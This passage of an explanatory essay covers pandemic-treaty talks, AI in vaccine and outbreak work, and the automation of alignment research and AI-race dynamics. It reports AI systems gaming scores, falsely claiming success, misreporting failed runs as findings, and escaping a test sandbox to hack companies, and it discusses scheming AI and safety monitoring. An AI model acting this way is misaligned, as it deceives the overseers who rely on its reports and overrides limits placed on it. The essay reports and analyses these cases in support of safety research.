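The 100 days also begin only when authorities declare an emergency, so a country could lose weeks before then and still meet the target. Nuzzo (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, points out that tests for the virus existed, but gaps in the system for using them delayed recognition of the outbreak.

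### A treaty without its annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, on 20 May 2025. It isn't in force yet because countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria. After that, 60 countries must ratify it. The United States took no part in the final negotiations and has left WHO.

Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that might cause a pandemic. In return, they would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The main treaty already sets a target for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their production available to WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

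A country cannot take back a sequence once it has published it, but the vaccines it expects in return arrive months later, when every government is under pressure to keep them. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one party cannot bind itself to keep its promise later. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians were unlikely to be able to afford. After South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights.

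African countries therefore insist that sharing and benefits have equal weight. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes their proposal that countries or regions always hold the samples and data. To get access, a manufacturer would have to accept the country's or region's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Pakistan's delegate said, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back."

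Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that withholding data gives these countries much power, since a company can often get the same virus elsewhere. Love also warns that the restrictions would slow scientists developing vaccines. Governments could instead impose the duty to share when they authorise or buy a product. This would be easier to enforce, but the governments with the most influence over manufacturers are mostly the rich ones that bought up the doses in 2020.

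Negotiators were due to finish in May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were still discussing how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and that some delegations saw no reason to rush. The ninth round ended in November with reports of considerable progress but no agreement. The new deadline is May 2027, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

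### Where AI has saved time

Most measured results so far are for vaccine design, which was already the fastest stage. In 2023 researchers led by the Chinese company Baidu published LinearDesign, an algorithm that chooses among the enormous number of mRNA sequences that encode the same protein. It took 11 minutes to find the best sequence, by its own criteria, for the Covid-19 spike protein. In mice, some of its designs produced up to 128 times as many antibodies as a conventional sequence, though people may not respond the same way. These designs also broke down more slowly, which could eventually mean smaller doses or less refrigeration.

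The VaxSeer system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helps choose which influenza strains to put in a vaccine. WHO has to choose about six months before the flu season because production takes that long. In a test on ten past seasons, VaxSeer's choices beat WHO's nine times for one major type of influenza, but matched or beat them only six times for another. The test measured how well each choice matched the viruses that later circulated, not how many people would have avoided illness. VaxSeer didn't save any time, but a better match would make the same doses more useful.

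Automated outbreak detection had only modest success in 2019. Late on 30 December, HealthMap, an automated system in Boston that scans news and social media, sent an alert about pneumonia in Wuhan. A human editor at ProMED, an email service for disease experts, published a more detailed warning about half an hour later. A doctor in Wuhan had reported the unusual cases to local officials three days earlier. Software could have given an earlier warning only if those officials had given it access to the reports.

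Earlier detection would prevent many infections. If cases double every two weeks, saving two weeks at any stage halves the number of people infected before the vaccine arrives, while saving two days cuts it by about 9%.

Trial planning offers the best evidence that AI can shorten a slow stage. In 2020 researchers at MIT used machine learning to forecast where infections would rise, and Johnson & Johnson placed trial sites there. Because cases were common at those sites, the company needed about 44,000 volunteers instead of the planned 60,000. The researchers estimate that they saved well over a month, though they were judging their own work and no one can rerun the trial without the forecasts. In September 2026 CEPI gave $3.9 million to three projects that will forecast the Bundibugyo outbreak, partly to help plan trials (CEPI, *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling*,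 2026).

### When missing knowledge is a protection

A group that wants to cause an outbreak also faces a knowledge bottleneck, which makes everyone else safer. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. Its members seem to have lacked practical skill as much as information. The patient, competent advice that an AI could give a struggling water utility could also help a group like this.

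Official assessments treat the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks as serious but uncertain. The International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of experts with the backing of about 30 governments, noted in February 2026 that several companies had added safeguards to new models and that their tests could not rule out the models helping novices develop biological weapons. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat cites a finding that almost a quarter of the most advanced biological AI tools raise immediate concerns about misuse. Neither assessment includes an estimate of how likely an attack is, and attackers would still need equipment, materials and practical skill.

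People trying to stop an outbreak need treaties, regulators' approval and the public's trust, while an attacker needs none of them. If AI made both sides equally knowledgeable, attackers might gain more, because knowledge was a larger part of what they lacked. This is a good reason to keep a few dangerous capabilities out of public models, even if doing so hinders some legitimate research. But one company's restrictions achieve little if another releases a similar model without safeguards.

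## AI alignment: whether AI can do the missing research

Safeguards on an AI model work only if its developers can make it behave as they intend. This is the problem of alignment, and nobody has solved it for AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had no way to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI. In its main alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model give more answers like the highly rated ones. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a 50,000-line program with a fault the rater can't find, training rewards the model for a program that only looks sound.

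Alignment looks like a knowledge bottleneck because a published solution would make a large difference. A training method is mostly software, so a developer who wanted to use it could probably start soon, on computers it already has. Competing developers might not all use it, but no treaty or budget can make them do so until someone has found the method.

Some of the missing knowledge is easy to collect. Researchers can ask an existing model a million questions, inspect its internal calculations, and retrain it to see what changes. But they cannot safely observe how a much more capable AI behaves when it has a real chance to do serious harm. Instead they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests and weak models trained to misbehave, and judge how far the results apply to more capable AI.

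### From a 2022 proposal to company plans

In 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed that people could first build an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to do alignment research as well as people can. It would help to align its successors, so people would not have to work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves. He called this first AI a "minimum viable product", a start-up term for the simplest useful version of a product.

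OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", whose work OpenAI would then scale up with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and gave it four years. But Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power, so its dissolution is weak evidence about whether the plan could work.

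The companies' newer plans are to automate AI research in general. According to The Decoder, OpenAI aimed to have an AI with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI could gain this ability soon, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

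Anthropic intends to study how far AI can take over the alignment training of its commercial-grade models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million grant for outside researchers, partly to support conceptual approaches that the leading companies are not pursuing.

### Starting with research that people can check

If AI speeds up the building of more capable AI while alignment research moves at the pace of a few human experts, the experts will probably run out of time. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, starts from this worry. Carlsmith argues that Leike's route should be no harder than the direct one, because anyone who could align a superintelligence could presumably also align an AI that is only as good as the best human researchers. The reverse may not be true, so Leike's route might work even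 if the direct one doesn't.

Carlsmith's main concern is how people would know that the AI's research was any good. He sorts research by how people check it.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | A precise score improves | Making a model better at predicting text; making it flatter users less often |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematical proof | Finding out which kinds of training make a model deceptive |
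| Conceptual research | People think and argue about it | Deciding whether a safety plan has overlooked a danger |

Carlsmith classifies research by how it can be checked, not by how deep its ideas are. He counts Einstein's theory of relativity as normal science, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test it.

His first step is to automate alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. People have a good record of judging such work. The experiments also suit AI well because they run on software, with full access to its inner workings, whereas a drug researcher may wait months for mice to respond. They often need less computing power than research on making AI more capable, too.

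The second step is to have these automated researchers improve the checking methods. They could hide recent results in string theory from an AI, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. They could have two AIs argue for opposite answers and find out which debate rules lead an uninformed judge to the truth. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see who catches them.

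Researchers could also study the AI that produces the work. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two, but not three. Researchers can train an AI on level one and see whether it does honest, competent work on level two. If it does, they have some reason to trust its work on level three.

In the third step, people use the improved methods to get trustworthy conceptual research from AI. The methods would only have to produce work as good as that of the best human researchers, even if some philosophical questions remained unsettled. The AI could then do a great deal of this work quickly.

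The first two steps are persuasive, since they resemble what researchers already do. The third is less certain, because a checking method that works in string theory, where somebody knows the answer, may fail on a safety plan, where nobody does. Carlsmith acknowledges that such tests are harder to run in conceptual fields. He thinks the plan has "a real shot" if the AI is not secretly working against it and developers give it enough time, staff and computing power.

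### How honest research can produce a wrong assessment

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the British government's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They think that even if the AIs doing the research are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal, the plan could still lead people to release a dangerous AI that they sincerely believe is safe.

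In their version of the plan, each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that the next one is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer puts the new AI to work, and it helps assess its own successor.

The trouble comes from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without written criteria. It is much harder to decide how much to infer from an honesty test about a model's behaviour when the stakes are real, and nobody can look up the answer afterwards.

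Human scientists misjudge such questions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. That mistake did little harm, but alignment researchers might discover a mistake only when an AI already in use does something harmful.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, of which reviewers can spot 90. If training removes those 90, only 10 remain, but reviewers can't spot any of them.

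AI can also make mistakes that a human researcher would not, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers will also have far more work to read and less time for each piece, and some of the arguments may eventually be too difficult for them to follow.

Tests of current models give some support to this concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They admit people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The tests are therefore good evidence that training leaves models with bad habits, but weaker evidence that reviewers will miss the resulting errors.

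Scientists' approval of a research idea can differ from the idea's quality. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports how 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI had derived from their own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, but a model trained on the scientists' ratings did much better and came close to the consistency of human reviewers. However, the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, so a model trained for their approval may learn that preference too.

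### Twenty results and one shared flaw

People can combine studies badly even if each one is sound within its stated limits. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose a safety case needs 20 results, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If all 20 instead depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and nothing else can go wrong, the chance is 95%.

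This safety case is therefore more likely to be sound if errors are shared than if they are independent, but an unsound one is much harder to recognise. Independent errors usually affect only one or two results, which may clash with the others, so researchers can find and correct them. Shared errors affect all the results or none, so the results agree whether they are right or wrong. Comparing them can't expose an error, and the risk remains 5% even if AI produces a thousand more results of the same kind.

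| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all 20 results are sound | 36% | 95% |
| Chance that all 20 are wrong | About 1 in 10²⁶ | 5% |
| What comparing the results can reveal | The few that clash with the rest | Nothing |
| If something is wrong, chance of finding it by redoing one result in an unrelated way | 8% | 100% |

A single check that does not depend on the shared assumption is more useful than any number of checks that do, but people may not know what the assumption is. Copies of the same AI will tend to share blind spots, and AIs from different companies may share some too, because they have learned from much of the same text.

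Shared assumptions are an even bigger problem when people count results as separate evidence for the same conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI is not scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. They give no figures, so suppose that the initial chance of scheming is 50%, and that each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the AI is not scheming and a 20% chance if it is.

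Ten independent reassuring papers would cut the probability of scheming to about one in a million. If the papers are all right or all wrong together, they count as one paper, and the probability is 20%. Even if researchers think there is only a one-in-ten chance of this, the probability of scheming is still about 10%. An eleventh paper of the same kind would then add almost nothing, and the researchers would learn more by testing whether the papers are independent.

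### Teaching AI to do fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues still think automated research is worth pursuing, but they conclude that developers must first learn to train AI to do fuzzy tasks reliably. They discuss two ways to do this.

One approach is to train an AI on a similar task that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an AI might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then be good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI will learn to predict the wrong thing. And if people can't judge the new tests, they can't directly measure whether the skill carried over.

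The other approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Usually this involves splitting a large question into smaller ones, or having AIs debate it. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one, but splitting helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

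Putting the parts back together is also difficult. Existing methods mostly assume that the parts combine like the steps of a proof. In a safety assessment, the parts are probabilities, and many of them may be wrong for the same reason. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed using diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to show which pieces of evidence depend on one another, but people can draw only the connections they know about.

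To test these methods, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can answer but whose answers non-experts cannot judge. Researchers could then see how close non-experts get to the experts' answers with an AI's help. They could also use research projects that finished after an AI's training data ended, or have one team hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find them.

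Another proposal is to have an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Its score would depend on how well a second AI, given only those studies, could predict the conclusions of the original research. People would then have less to read and fewer connections between results to understand.

These proposals closely resemble the experiments in Carlsmith's second step, so the two sides mostly agree about what to do next. They differ over how much people can trust the first step. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that ordinary experimental work can produce the first automated alignment researcher. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even ordinary experiments require many judgement calls, such as which behaviour to look for and how to interpret a transcript. If AI gets these slightly wrong in the same way each time, the evidence will already contain those errors when conceptual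 research begins.

### AI agents on problems with a score

Leike moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, and in 2026 he, Wen, Qiu and other colleagues tested an early part of his plan. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they gave nine Claude agents a problem that Leike's old team had studied. The problem is how a weak AI can teach a stronger one so that it brings out as much of the stronger one's ability as possible. The weak AI stands in for people, and the stronger one for an AI that is smarter than people.

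The score is the share of the gap between teacher and student that a method recovers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the student would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. A method that brings the student to 70% with only the teacher's help recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

The agents worked on judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Each started with a different broad direction in its own workspace, and they shared their findings on a forum. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and scored 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

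Some of that advantage came from the rules. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep the luckiest attempt. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, even though they had designed the test to resist cheating. The humans also had much less than 800 hours.

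A method that solves the problem should also work in other settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and computer code. The best idea worked on both, but the other failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor there. They then tried one of the top ideas in Anthropic's own training system, on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they did not adapt the idea well, but this result matters most for the plan, and so far it is disappointing.

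*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a wider range of problems and checked more carefully whether the solutions generalised. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, invented training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per method.

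A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five public tests. With two tests, for example, a method that closed 64% of the gap to a perfect score on one and 16% on the other would score √(0.64 × 0.16), or 32%. A method that made no improvement on one test would score zero, however well it did on the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

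For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to other tests, so the success depended largely on people choosing several good tests beforehand.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that the researchers worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They suggest that people choose the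 tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

The most relevant result for Leike's plan is an early trial in which a weaker model helped align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, training on only about 2,400 examples brought that version to 65% in an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

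This result is impressive for so little data, but the audit covers only behaviours that people already know to look for. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents cannot search for a fix to a problem that nobody has a test for. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good tests, which is itself partly a fuzzy task.

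### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Most research does not come with a score. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

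In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models met 65% of these standards on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised their output on every task, so this would not have saved two-thirds of the work. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

GPT-6 Astra made an error of the kind that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a safety test, the same mistake could make a model that had hit its output limit look like one that had refused to do harm. Epoch's staff noticed the mistake, but they were checking a handful of tasks with great care.

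Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and fail to identify which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem if they are to help judge research.

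These tasks are few, and none is specifically alignment research. The results are also likely to go out of date quickly. Epoch dropped one simple charting task from the October test because a model could usually do it on the first try. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average score rose by 17 points within about a month.

### Whether capability research speeds up more

Capability research, which aims to make AI more powerful, seems easier to automate than alignment research because its results are easier to check. Suppose that 80% of capability research and 40% of alignment research is easy to check, and that AI does the easy-to-check part ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest. Capability research then becomes 3.6 times as fast, and alignment research only 1.6 times.

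| | Capability research | Alignment research | Alignment research after better methods of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that is easy to check | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Speed compared with before | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The last column assumes that Carlsmith's second step succeeds and makes half of the hard-to-check alignment work easy to check. This closes more than half of the gap. Nobody has measured the real shares, so the example shows only how differences in how easy work is to check can lead to differences in speed.

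Direct evidence about capability research is mixed. On a fixed test of making training code run faster, Anthropic's models sped up the code about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person gets about a fourfold speedup in four to eight hours. But a research project involves much more than making code faster.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of such a project. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better way of training AI. It compared their results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. Fable 5 achieved none of the human method's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of it, after an adjustment for how slowly its own method ran, apparently by copying older ideas.

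Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then reported the results misleadingly. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still could not match it. The measurable results of capability research therefore did not make it easy to automate or remove the need for people to check the work.

Agents beat people at alignment problems in the same year that they failed at this one. The size of the project and the strength of the competition probably explain the difference more than whether the subject is alignment or capability. The alignment agents had small, quick experiments and competed against people who had little time or no chance to revise their ideas. The capability agents had to match a published success that had taken a full research project.

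A shortage of chips also limits alignment research less than capability research. Large training runs need enormous numbers of chips, and better ideas do not make chips arrive much sooner, but many alignment experiments are smaller. This advantage may shrink, because Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, which would make each experiment long and expensive. They think alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

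Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies need to check AI's work in every field, including medicine and business strategy. This gives them good commercial reasons to develop better checking methods, which alignment researchers could borrow. But he acknowledges that these methods may arrive too late, because companies could concentrate on automating capability research first.

Mistakes also do less harm in capability research. A company that wastes a training run on a bad idea will usually see a disappointing score and can try something else. If it relies on a bad safety assessment, it may not notice the problem until the model is in use.

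## Competition among AI developers: whether safety knowledge would be used

Suppose alignment researchers publish a training method that reliably makes an AI do what its developers intend, but it adds three months to the training of each new model and makes the model slightly worse at writing code. Without these drawbacks, every developer would probably use the method, since none of them wants a product that disobeys. With the delay, each developer also has to consider what its rivals will do in those three months.

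A developer could accept the delay if it had a long lead or if its customers insisted on the method, but one only three weeks ahead of its nearest rival would lose its lead. Using the method would make everyone slightly safer, while only the developer using it would be delayed. The developer would therefore have the same reason to free ride as a country deciding whether to give up CFCs.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

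### A race in which haste can win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this problem as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

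Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The value of *μ* sets how much ability matters compared with haste. When *μ* is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by skipping precautions.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing just under *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety down to that level to stay ahead. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a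 safety level of 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time.

Now suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts safety slightly changes who wins only if it is almost level with a rival, but it makes disaster more likely in every race it would have won anyway. Each team therefore chooses a safety level equal to the lower of *μ*/(*en*) and 1. The following chances of disaster come from the paper's formulas.

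| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. In the first row, two such teams take full precautions, but once they can see how close they are, the leader takes fewer to stay ahead. In the third row, however, where enmity is low and haste matters a lot, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own capability, because a leader can see when it has a comfortable lead.

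The model can also be used to estimate what better alignment research would achieve, although the paper does not discuss this. If each unit of safety slowed a team half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling *μ*. For two fully informed teams with *e* and *μ* both at 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 42%. It would be 23% if safety slowed teams a quarter as much, and 10% if it slowed them a tenth as much. Close races stay dangerous in the model until safety barely slows teams at all.

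### What the model leaves out

AI companies publish test scores for each model they release, so they know roughly where their rivals stand, and the leaders are often close. This situation resembles the one in the most dangerous column of the table, though the companies know less about one another's unreleased models.

However, the paper's warning about information applies only to information about capabilities. In its model, teams cannot inspect one another's precautions or make a deal that depends on them. If they could, two closely matched teams might both agree to be careful. The model is therefore a reason not to publicize who is ahead, but not an argument against safety inspections. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of a dangerous race.

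In the model, precautions only slow a team down. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that an AI may need some safety to be effective in the real world. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good example because it made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved, and developers adopted it without a treaty.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This anecdote comes from the head of a company that benefits from it, but the effect is plausible for practices that outsiders can see. It is less likely for precautions against dangers that have not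 yet appeared.

Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. Its teams know exactly how likely their AI is to cause a disaster, while real developers have to guess. A developer that underestimates the danger will take fewer precautions and so is more likely to win.

The model also assumes a single race with one winner, so nobody can learn from a near miss. In practice, a developer will sometimes stop alone, at least for a while, when its own system has just gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident forced OpenAI to pause training.

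### Four tests of the companies' intentions

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposed slowing AI development in three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

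Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies broke competition law by agreeing to improve their products more slowly (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some safety discussions, while Altman said that the work didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

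The court has not decided whether the chief executives' public statements amounted to an agreement. But the suit shows that antitrust law could be an obstacle to agreement even if every company wanted to slow down. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had warned that fear of such suits might deter companies from useful cooperation on safety. The law exists for a good reason, though, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can use the agreement to protect their profits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid most of this difficulty.

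President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on 29 September he signed an accord with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists the accord's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards.

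Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the controls must achieve. The accord shows some willingness to act and some agreement, at least about procedures. Its weakness is enforcement, because the commitments are voluntary.

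The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France led in November, is weaker on both agreement and enforcement. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta were willing to make some commitments, since they had signed the White House accord. But a promise that leaves out two leading developers and the two leading countries gives the signatories little assurance.

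Missing knowledge is most obvious inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models are hard to contain in internal tests, and that researchers have no technical solution. Some think they will find one, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared that executives would put profit before safety, which would be a lack of will rather than a lack of knowledge.

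OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security, and might slow down or hold back again "even when it costs us". The sources are anonymous, and many disagree about the remedy. Still, both companies are apparently withholding models they could sell, so competition does not override every concern.

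Much of the competition continues even when a company withholds a model from customers, however, because the company can still use the model to write code and design its successor. That use may be worth more than the lost sales. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It would be harder for a company to stop training or using a powerful model while its rivals went on, and promises to do this have not always lasted. According to Frontier Voices' *Competition*, Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more capable models, in February 2026.

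### Research first

The simplest explanation for the staff's fears is that nobody knows how to control these models. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. If so, there would be no sound alignment methods for an agreement to require. By contrast, governments could write good rules against CFCs because chemists could identify these chemicals and suggest possible replacements.

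Supporters of putting research first can also point out that useful methods spread easily. Companies don't need a treaty to adopt a technique that makes their products more reliable, just as Pakistani factories didn't need one to buy solar panels. A research team can begin work without the consent of China, Congress or a competitor, and finding a cheap enough method would remove most of the political problem.

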